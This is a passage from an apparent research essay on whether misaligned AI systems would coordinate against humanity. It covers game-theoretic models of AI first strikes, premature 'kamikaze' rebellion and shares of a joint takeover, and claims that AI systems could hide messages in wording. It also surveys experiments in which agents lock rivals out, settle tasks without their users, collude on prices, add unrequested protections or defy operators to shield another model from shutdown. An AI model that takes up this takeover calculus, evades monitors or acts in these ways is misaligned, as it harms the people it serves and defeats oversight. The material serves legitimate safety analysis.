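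All of this is simpler if each system has an explicit utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. No one has identified such a function in current language models. In another discussion, a defender of merging replied that two systems might be able to isolate the parts of their networks that represent their values and build a successor that weighs the outputs of both. Systems whose values were easy to isolate could merge more easily, and so might outcompete the others. The defender also expected self-improving systems to develop an explicit goal eventually, because it would protect them from manipulation and gradual changes in their values.

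These replies are more convincing for distant, very advanced systems than for the first dangerous ones. Even without explicit goals, A and B could train a successor with a reward that counted both their interests. But the successor might learn a goal that merely correlated with the reward, so A and B would face the same alignment problem as human developers. If value fragility is true, a small error could make the future the successor created worthless to both. Two systems that believed this might prefer to divide the resources and each keep control of its own half.

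Human oversight could also prevent a merger. An AI system that lets people shut it down or change it cannot guarantee that it will stay merged with a system that doesn't allow this. AI systems can also break some promises more easily than people can, although software may make other promises easier to verify. A person who cheats has a body that the police can find, as one commenter noted, while an AI system might copy itself to machines anywhere in the world.

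### Gains from striking first

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect bargaining to fail when one advanced AI system can eliminate another. They ask whether one superintelligent system or several would shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. In their simplest model, one system starts ahead and tries to attack, while a second tries to build a defence. The attack succeeds if

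attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. The defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If both systems had fewer resources and needed half as long again, the attack would take 150 days, but the defence would be ready on day 126 and both would survive.

The leader will not necessarily attack, because the attack could fail. If p is its chance of success, attacking is worthwhile when

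p × (value of victory) + (1 − p) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking.

If the leading AI system values victory at 100, not attacking at 50 and a failed attack at 40, attacking is worthwhile when its chance of winning is above about 17%. If other systems would retaliate after a failed attack and leave it with nothing, it would need a chance above 50%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect fewer attacks if each system is unsure whether it is ahead, or if there are many systems to defeat.

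Their model assumes that the systems do not bargain, and they defend this with Fearon's points about private information and commitment. If the second system gives something up to avoid an attack, the leader can accept it and still attack later. They allow for exceptions if developers design AI systems to be honest and keep agreements with each other, or if the systems have a lot to gain from trade. Inspecting code or building a joint successor might also make bargaining possible, but both take time, and a leader that can win within days has little reason to wait for its rival to prove that it is trustworthy.

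AI systems with similar goals have less reason to attack each other, but similarity could also make conflict more likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a group of systems to be harder to defeat if its members have different vulnerabilities. If all the systems ran on variants of one model, a single flaw might allow the leader to disable them all. They also think that different kinds of systems would have more to gain from trade, which would make peace more attractive.

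The forum essay about paperclips and pencils describes how the advantage of striking first could break up an alliance against humanity. The table shows each system's percentage chance of ending up in control, with A's first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| A attacks | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

If two AI systems with different goals, A and B, both wait to attack, they build up power together and are certain to defeat humanity, and then each has an even chance against the other. But they face a prisoner's dilemma. A does slightly better by attacking if B waits, and much better by attacking if B attacks. The same is true for B, so both attack and humanity will probably survive. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems join forces first and divide the world later, has a similar weakness, because each partner knows that a fight may follow victory and has a reason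 to start it early.

In this example, whether the alliance holds depends on a very small advantage to attacking. Suppose A values B's victory at s times its own. If B waits, attacking is worth 51 + 10s to A and waiting is worth 50 + 50s, so waiting is better when s is above 1/40. A little overlap in goals would therefore be enough to keep A from betraying a partner that waits. A would still attack if it expected B to attack, unless s were above about a third, so the two would also need some trust. Under severe value fragility, with s at a thousandth, A would still do better by attacking a partner that waits.

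Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are probably safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome when one system takes over. If many survive, about 10% of them should be aligned, and people might also gain influence by joining a coalition. The main danger is a long war between the systems in which people become casualties.

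This reasoning assumes that whether one system is aligned is largely independent of whether the others are. If Hubinger is right that similar systems will either all be aligned or all be misaligned, humanity still has only a 10% chance of having any on its side, however many there are.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks several powerful systems are more likely than a single ruler. He expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns, physical limits to slow hardware growth, and competitors to stay close in capability. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, close competition means a short lag between competitors, which makes a successful first strike less likely, though the leader still wins if attacking is faster than defending.

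### Systems that expect to be outpaced or replaced

A misaligned system that is too weak to take over might wait until it is stronger. But its rivals may be growing stronger too, or its developer may be about to replace it. The forum essay describes this as a choice between attacking too early, when people can still win, and too late, when another AI system will. Its simplest model assumes that each of N systems has an equal chance of winning the war that follows humanity's defeat. A system's chance of ending up in control is then

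(chance of defeating humanity) ÷ N.

Suppose the first system starts with a 1% chance of defeating humanity, and that this chance doubles every year until it reaches 100%. The table shows the system's chance of ending up in control if it attacks after various delays.

| Years it waits | Chance of defeating humanity | Chance of control if N grows by half each year | Chance of control if N triples each year |
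|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 64% | 5.6% | 0.09% |
| 8 | 100% | 3.9% | 0.02% |

If the number of systems grows slowly, the first one should wait until it is almost certain to defeat humanity and then attack before more rivals appear. If the number grows quickly, its chance of success is highest on the first day, so it should attack then, even though that chance is only 1%. The essay calls this the kamikaze scenario. A system that improves slowly has the most reason to attack immediately, so people might see many failed attempts before they face a system that could succeed.

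The same pressure could arise between versions of one product if, for example, the current version wants blue paperclips and the next will want red ones. Hubinger describes this case, in which a system has to act before its developer replaces it.

One commenter doubted that these early attacks should make people feel safer. A system that attacks with a 10% chance of success must expect a stronger system to stop it if it waits. If the stronger system is aligned, people will probably be safe anyway, and if it is misaligned, they may have very little time to use the warning. The commenter assumes that the attacking system is right about its rivals. A system might overestimate them and attack years too soon, which would give people much more time.

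The model also leaves out bargaining. A system with a 1% chance of gaining control should accept any guaranteed offer it values more than that chance, so its rivals could prevent a rebellion by conceding very little. Premature rebellion therefore requires one of the usual causes of war. The most likely is that rivals cannot credibly commit to a deal, because a system that is about to lose all its power cannot punish anyone who breaks a promise to it. Shared goals would also make rebellion less likely, because a system that valued its successor's victory nearly as much as its own would gain little by attacking.

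Weak systems might also form an alliance that pools its knowledge and destroys any AI system that refuses to join, which is probably the worst case for humanity, according to the essay. Alternatively, whenever one system came close to winning, all the others might unite with people to stop it, then turn on the next leader. Either pattern can occur among systems with completely different goals, so we can't predict which side a system will take from differences in goals alone.

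### What each system would gain from a joint takeover

Even if AI systems could make perfectly reliable deals with each other, they might not find a takeover worth joining. Carlsmith points out that if a takeover requires many AI systems with slightly different values, each can expect a much smaller share of what they win.

Suppose control of the world is worth 100 to a system, its present position is worth 20, and a failed takeover leaves it with nothing. If the system can act alone with a 50% chance of success, a takeover is worth 50 on average, so it should try. If it needs nine equal partners and doesn't value what they get, its share is worth only 10, so it should refuse even if success is certain. But if it values its partners' shares at half its own, a successful takeover is worth 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55. At a 50% chance of success, that is 27.5 on average, which is more than 20, so it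 should join.

Value fragility can therefore protect people without making AI systems fight each other, because it leaves each member of a large conspiracy with too small a reward. The protection is weaker against copies with a shared goal, since each copy values everything the group gains. It may also fail against systems that value a tenth of the world nearly as much as all of it. But such systems would be almost as content with a small share that they received without a takeover.

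## Whether AI systems treat each other better than they treat humans

If AI systems with different goals can bargain with each other, they may be able to bargain with people too. Premise 4 is that AI systems will find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. The arguments for it are mostly about how well AI systems could negotiate, while the experiments mostly measure how current models treat different partners.

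### Faster communication between AI systems

Some people hope to control several misaligned AI systems by playing them off against each other. If each system's goals conflict with the others' as well as with people's, people could arrange for each to gain by betraying the rest. An essay on the Alignment Forum argues that this plan would fail even if the systems were hostile to each other, because they could negotiate faster and more precisely with each other than people could with any of them.

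The essay compares people to a pre-industrial tribe that meets two colonial powers. The powers hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe makes one of them a good offer, to lead it to valuable resources and its rival into a trap. But before the next meeting with the tribe, the two powers meet many times to argue about territory and trade. One of them hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another dispute, which makes the other suspicious and the trap less likely to work. Eventually the second power makes a better offer than the tribe's, and the two divide the land between them. They feel no loyalty to each other, and the tribe loses because it was absent from most of the negotiations.

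A simple example shows why speed could matter. Suppose AI systems A and B and a group of people are dividing 100 units, and any two parties can impose a split on the third. The people offer A 60 and plan to keep 40. B would get nothing, so it offers A 70 and plans to keep 30. The people could then offer B 40 to change sides. No split is stable, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the others more. The result depends on who makes the last offer before a deal takes effect. If A and B can exchange a thousand offers in the time people need to make one, people will usually be left out.

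People could respond by announcing an offer that rises automatically to match any rival bid, or by having AI systems they trust negotiate for them. They could also slow A and B down. Developers run the machines on which AI systems communicate, so they could read the systems' messages and limit how often they communicate, whereas the tribe could not read the colonists' letters or decide how often they met.

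The essay argues that advanced systems could hide messages in slight changes of wording or odd programming habits. They might not even need messages. It argues that better reasoners should converge on the same methods because they are all reasoning about the same reality, so each system could predict what the others would decide. Similarly, two criminals who know each other well may invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. A third whom they barely know will contradict them, although nobody meant to betray him.

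This part of the argument is weaker. Copies of a model often name the same city or number without communicating, but agreeing on a secret plan and how to divide the gains is much harder. The argument from speed is more convincing. It requires neither shared goals nor similar training, so if it is right, premise 4 could be true even of AI systems that share little besides speed.

### Making AI systems more like people

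AI systems may have more in common with people than the colonists had with the tribe. They learn from human writing, which is full of accounts of people bargaining, keeping promises and breaking them. In the Bargaining Table game, a model paired with a person earned more than two people did, because the model and the person often arrived at the same obvious way to divide the discs. But models can still be more like each other than like people. Two leading models agreed with each other several times as much as two human readers did about which sentences in a document were important.

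Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people should make AI systems more similar to humans. One reason is that enemies need something in common to keep a war limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If the chance that the enemy will limit itself is q, a side can expect 0.4q from limiting itself and 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) from fighting a total war, so limiting itself is better only when q is above 0.5.

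Human enemies have often reached that level of trust without an explicit agreement, by treating a focal point, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons, as a line that neither should cross. Goldstein fears that people and AI systems would have too few focal points, because AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory that humans could spare in return for AI systems sparing theirs. He suggests giving AI systems physical territory, designing them to analyse information as humans do, and letting them take part in democratic institutions, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own.

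These proposals treat the advantage in premise 4 as something people could reduce, but they also have drawbacks. Giving AI systems territory would make them more powerful, and Goldstein considers shifts in power a major cause of war. Systems that think like people might also want what people want and compete with them for it.

### Tools for building trust

The commenter on Karnofsky's essay who saw trust as the main obstacle to an AI conspiracy argued that the difficulty of creating trust between AI systems is linked to the difficulty of aligning them. If one system could learn another's goals by inspecting its weights, the other system's developer could do the same, with much better access. Stories of an AI takeover often assume instead that trust between AI systems is easy to create and alignment is hard. The commenter also saw no clear reason why systems with different owners would be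 transparent to each other, whereas a company has an obvious reason to inspect the systems it runs.

Others in the discussion objected that a system much more intelligent than the inspection tools could evade them. One participant replied that people would use each new generation of AI to build better tools. Whether that works depends partly on whether the AI systems that build the tools are trustworthy. The commenter's argument is strongest while developers control the weights and the computers. The tools would no longer protect people if AI systems had copied themselves elsewhere and could use the same tools in private.

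Inspection could help people trust an AI system, but people would have to make their own promises believable in some other way.

### Bargains with people

People have long relied on courts to make agreements with strangers. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to give AI systems economic rights like those of a company, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI system that could sue its developer would have more reason to believe the developer's promises. Two AI systems could also use courts to enforce agreements with each other, but no court would enforce an agreement to overthrow its own government. Legal rights would therefore help AI systems make deals with humans more than they would help them conspire against humans.

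A reader of Redwood Research's blog argued that deals might work even with badly misaligned systems if people bound themselves to keep their side. The reader expected AI systems to know that people are not always trustworthy.

Suppose a conspiracy has a 40% chance of success and would give system A a share worth 50. Joining is then worth 20 to A if its partners are certain to keep their promises. People offer A 30 for evidence that exposes the plan. Let a be the chance that the other AI systems would keep their word and h the chance that people would, and suppose that A gets nothing from a broken promise. Exposing the plan is better for A when

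30h > 20a, or h > 2a/3.

If A trusts its partners completely, people need to be only 67% reliable for A to prefer their offer. If A thinks its partners have a 50% chance of cheating it, 33% is enough. A doesn't have to trust people more than it trusts other AI systems, because the people's offer doesn't depend on winning a war. But if A's share were worth 100, joining would be worth 40, and even a fully reliable promise of 30 wouldn't persuade a system that fully trusted its partners.

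People would also have to check A's claims, since A could invent a conspiracy to collect the reward. Goldstein identifies two more obstacles. Many people may assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so never make an offer. Some bargains also change the balance of power, so that one side can demand more later. People gain this advantage if AI systems accept an off-switch, and AI systems gain it if people let them improve themselves.

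### Preference for AI-written text

Researchers can test whether current models already favour other AI systems. The clearest test would put a model in the same situation twice and change only whether its partner is an AI system or a person, but most experiments don't do this.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer items described by an AI system. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then saw a human and an AI description of the same item and chose between them when recommending a product, paper or film. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and did not say who had written what. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, did a similar task with text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

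| Item and writer of the AI text | Models choosing the AI version | People choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The models chose the AI version more often than people did in every case but one. Their preference may be stronger than the table shows, because some models tended to pick whichever text came first. If a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content and prefers the AI version in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks the AI version only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%).

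The experiment compares AI systems with humans only as writers, and the models had to infer the writer from the text, if they did so at all. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggested that the models might just prefer a certain style, or that the human texts might be less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that online sellers often hire professional writers and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They had also defined the bias as how much more the models preferred AI text than people did, so better writing should not count as bias if people can recognise it too. But they accepted that the models might be responding to style, and argued that people who do their own writing would be worse off either way.

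The human comparison was small, and the film summaries may have differed in more than style, because the models wrote them from only a title and a year. But the gap for products is too large to dismiss for these reasons. Laurito and colleagues warn that people may have to pay for AI writing help to be treated fairly, and that AI agents might eventually trade mainly with each other.

Style matters for premise 4 because anyone can copy it. A human seller who has a model rewrite an advertisement gets the same advantage as an AI seller. A buyer's model that prefers the rewritten advertisement is not favoring another AI system over people.

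If the preference came from loyalty to one's own kind, each model should like its own writing best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this on 21,828 choices from the original experiment. After adjusting for how appealing each model's text was and how often each model chose AI text, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would very probably have detected an advantage of 5 points, but might have missed one of 2.

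All five models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time. They seem to have similar preferences, as one would expect if they had learned from similar text. Żatuchin also cites research in which models judging text gave higher scores to wording that was predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. The models could therefore have preferred GPT-4's descriptions because the wording was familiar, without recognising the writer. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says the question is relevant to its business, though others can check the calculations against public data. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin cites later experiments in which models gave other models from their own family scores 3 to 12 points higher.

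### Regard for other models

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how newer models treat one another. Welfare regard is a disposition to consider, for another's own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. The researchers could observe only behaviour that looked like welfare regard. They tested Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings. In one, a model managed a subagent whose code had received insulting comments, and the model could comfort the subagent or report the reviewer. In another, a model's jobs filled a shared computing queue, and a second agent could make no progress unless the model gave up some of its places. In other settings, a model watched an agent post about struggling with a difficult proof, or had to design an experiment that might harm the model it was studying.

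Across the settings, Claude showed apparent regard 38% of the time, and the other models did so 27% to 32% of the time. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. The average gap between a model's own family and other families was at most 13 percentage points. Claude's bias appeared in five of the seven settings, but in one of those five it did not recur when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini's bias came mainly from the settings with the insulted subagent and the struggling agent.

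The researchers then gave some of Claude's partners false names. In a setting where agents needed the same resources, Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with a real Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. The label clearly affected whether Claude shared, while the partner's true identity had no significant effect. Claude rarely gave the name as its reason. It usually said it shared because doing so was efficient, or refused because it needed to focus on its own task.

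This counts against the idea that similar systems recognise each other by how they think. A person could exploit the bias by introducing an agent as Claude. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a model might reasonably trust its own family more because it can predict how its members reason. But Claude did not say it trusted those models more, and it rated the abilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about equally.

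Another possible explanation is that models imitate human behaviour. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some of the fine-tuned ones, wrote more favourably about "us" and more negatively about "them". A model that sees that its partner has the same name may favour that partner in the same way.

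Some of Claude's behaviour looks more like ordinary kindness than loyalty to other AIs. It was far more likely to abandon its task for an agent that expressed great distress, and it intervened less often in hostile conversations as the drawbacks of intervening grew. It also showed more concern for larger models, whichever company had made them, and sometimes explained that a small model was unlikely to suffer. Claude might well give people in distress the same help. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should bring the same core values to its dealings with other AI systems as with humans.

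All the recipients were AI systems, so these results compare one model family with another and can't show whether models favour AI systems over people. The shared queue comes closest to testing this, because an agent that gives up its places may delay its own user's work. Models that designed experiments also added protections that the user had not requested. When an experiment put its subject in an impossible situation, Claude gave the subject a way to leave 29% of the time. But such protections appeared in only 3% of experiments that measured whether models cheat for reward, compared with 43% when the user was just curious. Models almost never refused the research that Cassel and colleagues considered most valuable for safety, and the researchers saw no secret sabotage. In other research, leading models have gone against their operators' wishes in order to protect another model from shutdown.

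Experiments on cooperation also tend to lack a human partner. Kundu and colleagues found that models cooperated more reliably when they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged for themselves how similar they were. They usually judged the similarity to be high. The models did not read any person's reasoning, though, and a model might judge a person who explained a decision clearly to be just as similar.

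### Choices between AI systems and people

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how AI agents treat each other with how they treat humans. The researchers divided 64 AI agents into two groups and had each agent split points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options. The middle options treated both recipients about equally, while those towards either end favoured one at the other's expense. Psychologists have long used such tasks to show that people favour their own group even when group membership is meaningless.

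The agents showed the same bias when both groups were AI agents. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared, and the agents chose options near the middle. They therefore treated a group of humans better than a rival group of AI agents, which is the opposite of what premise 4 predicts. The recipients' writing style can't explain this, because the agents saw only group labels. But the agents may have been following a learned rule about treating people fairly, and the points in the game had no real value. Wang and colleagues also found that the bias could return when agents were unsure whether the others were really human.

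An older experiment points the same way. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), a model received $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return any amount of it. Most models sent less to AI players than to humans, according to Cassel and colleagues. This could mean that the models cared less about AI players, or that they expected AI players to be selfish and return less. The models tested are also several generations old.

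A model's trust in people can change with the text it is trained on. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. Every set of texts described the same 1,625 situations, but in one set the users mostly wanted to help others and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The models then played the trust game. The table shows how much of its $10 a model sent after seeing the results of ten earlier exchanges, in which the partner had returned either a generous amount or very little.

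| Partner and record | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device, generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

With the random device, a machine decided how much money came back, but the other player still kept the rest. Models trained on text about exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record but most of their money when a device had the same record, so the training had reduced their trust in people specifically. In games without a record, the amount models sent also depended less on which training they had received when the recipient was an AI agent than when it was a person. The pattern was weaker in a second model, OLMo, which sent more to the device than to the person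 after either kind of training.

These are simulated games, and a model that has read thousands of documents about dishonest users may partly be acting out the world they describe. But the effect also appeared in ordinary work, where the distrustful models saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. Models' stated beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up only 1% of the training text. Real training data contains many reports of fraud and other misuse of AI, so a developer could unintentionally make its models less willing to cooperate with people. Another developer with different data might get the opposite result.

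Coordination also depends on how people behave. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT usually cooperated with a human in a single prisoner's dilemma. In another, people and models reached high levels of mutual cooperation when they talked before playing and the model was instructed to care about fairness. But in a third, people became less trusting, less cooperative and less fair when they learned that the other player was GPT. Premise 4 could therefore come true partly because people refuse to cooperate with AI systems that would have cooperated with them.

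Better communication might reduce that distrust. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes it as one of the most reliable ways to increase cooperation between people, but researchers have hardly tested it between people and AI systems. To test the argument from speed, they could have two models and a person bargain over the same money, and vary how many messages the models can exchange before the person replies.

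## What AI agents have done when working side by side

Most of the evidence on how AI systems treat each other comes from short games and imagined situations. In 2026 researchers also put groups of agents to work for hours on shared software, calendars and budgets. Investigators found thousands of other agents that had started working together without being asked.

Similar agents may cooperate or fight because their goals match or conflict, because they reason alike, because the task rewards that behaviour, or because they can talk to each other. Shared goals and similar reasoning could come from similar training, so they bear on premises 2 and 3. The task's rewards and the ability to talk could produce the same behaviour in agents with nothing in common. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing some of the agents with a different model or with people and keeping everything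 else the same, but they have rarely done so.

### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three instances of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and only one could succeed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

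All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, either one instance shut out the others by force or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three instances accepted.

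Even instances of the stronger Mythos models often locked out their rivals before reversing this and making peace. In many of the runs that ended well, the instances left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they settled the matter themselves with a contest over which version performed best. The instance working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up what their users had asked for, under an agreement in which those users had no say.

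Identical weights did not prevent conflict. The instances may have had the same indexical goal, such as following their own user's instructions, but those instructions were incompatible. Similar reasoning could have made the conflict worse at first, since every instance made the same hostile assumption. It could have helped later, when each had to guess what the others would accept. They had no direct channel at the start, so they had to leave messages where the others would find them. Anthropic reported no runs with three different models, so we can't tell whether copies fight less or make peace sooner than different models would.

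### When everyone makes the same choice

Anthropic also found that agents running on one model often made the same choice when they had countless options. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of the code the same name. Agents in a writing workshop repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, over half of the agents built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

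Such habits do harm when agents need to spread out. In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests. In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which greatly lowered their rewards.

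These examples suggest that similar reasoning played a part, but Anthropic did not compare them with mixed groups. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. In its experiment, each of nine agents could send a request to one of two places, A or B, or wait. The group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. In one condition all nine agents saw the same random number, and in another each saw a different one. The researchers used the same prompts in both conditions and changed only which agents were grouped together.

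With one model, putting different, meaningless numbers in the agents' prompts made the choices within each group more varied, and nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs. The total choosing A barely changed, at 158 of 216 agents compared with 160 without the numbers. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude.

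### Separate agents for separate users

Groups of agents do well when their members can work independently. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Separate agents that could not communicate found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. Much of the difference arose because the group could search anywhere in the code, while the separate agents had to search particular parts. In those parts, the group and the separate agents were about equally efficient.

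Agents did worse when they depended on each other. Groups of 10 to 80 agents built computer games together, and all the games were bad. Agents running on older models made many conflicting changes, then abandoned them. Those running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by leaving each other's code alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

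Instances of one model can also fail to share what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one of them pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, but Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models 17% to 36%. Believing each other more readily would not completely solve this, because in another test, where one of an agent's four sources sometimes lied, the Sonnet models made worse decisions the more that source lied.

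*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users wanted different things. Its 77 scenarios involved researchers sharing a budget for running AI models, programmers trying to finish code before a deadline, patients competing for clinic appointments, and groups ordering food or booking a trip. The study compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each user, all running on the same model. The table shows the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could communicate. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The other figures are shares of the best possible result.

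| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Conflicting requests explain only part of this gap. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to put off urgent patients by offering alternatives, to act on information from any caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams then succeeded 95% of the time, more often than the single agent, although the patients were still competing for the same appointments. In the computing budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet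 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader to the Claude teams improved their results at every team size.

To test the effect of messaging, the researchers also ran teams whose agents could not send messages. With the computing budget, messages raised the Opus 5 teams' result from 7% to 30%. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams scored 81% without direct messages and 69.5% with them, perhaps because they could still read shared notes about patients. In the orders and bookings, someone had nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that completed the purchase, but in about a third to a half of cases that agent acted before receiving it.

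Models also differed in how they treated other users' agents. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another agent's jobs without its consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced better results for the group than other runs of the same scenario, so leaving other agents' jobs alone does not necessarily help the group.

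The single agent differed from the teams in two ways, since it served every user and had all their information. Testing a team whose agents all served one user, but each had only part of the information, would show how much of the gap came from agents serving different users. Testing teams that mixed models would show whether similarity between agents helped or hurt.

### Teams with a common goal

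Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, removed the conflict between users. One manager and eight programmers, all instances of the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so catching 27 cases cost at least

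27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500,

or $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving money and saving patients.

Teams put much more weight on saving money than a single instance of the same model did. Their programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases, and the gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have the larger gap. In a second task, where agents had to choose between spreading less misinformation and attracting more readers, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

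The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Team members were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The AI model that identified the behaviours had information about how each run ended, which could have influenced its judgements, though it had to support each judgement with a quotation. The behaviours explained the gap less well in the misinformation task.

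A group chat and mutual review did not reliably solve the problem. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have the manager write down what safety required. The agents in each team had identical weights, a common goal and, in some versions, an open communication channel, yet the teams still behaved differently from one instance working alone. Premise 3 therefore requires someone in the group to take charge, as well as shared goals. Copies that conspired would have the same weakness unless some of them appointed themselves leaders. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and never mixed different models in a team, so we don't know whether a mixed team would share responsibility better or worse.

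### Agreements on price

Agents cooperated more easily when they had a clear reason to. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents without one matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

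The agents didn't need a shared goal for this, because each earned more if prices stayed high. They didn't need a private channel either. Similar reasoning may have helped them settle on the same price, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed hard. How far the price stays above cost is better evidence, but Anthropic gives no figure for it. It also reports no market in which the sellers ran on different companies' models. As in the German petrol market, the collusion harms customers more than the people the agents work for.

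### Thousands of messages on public wikis

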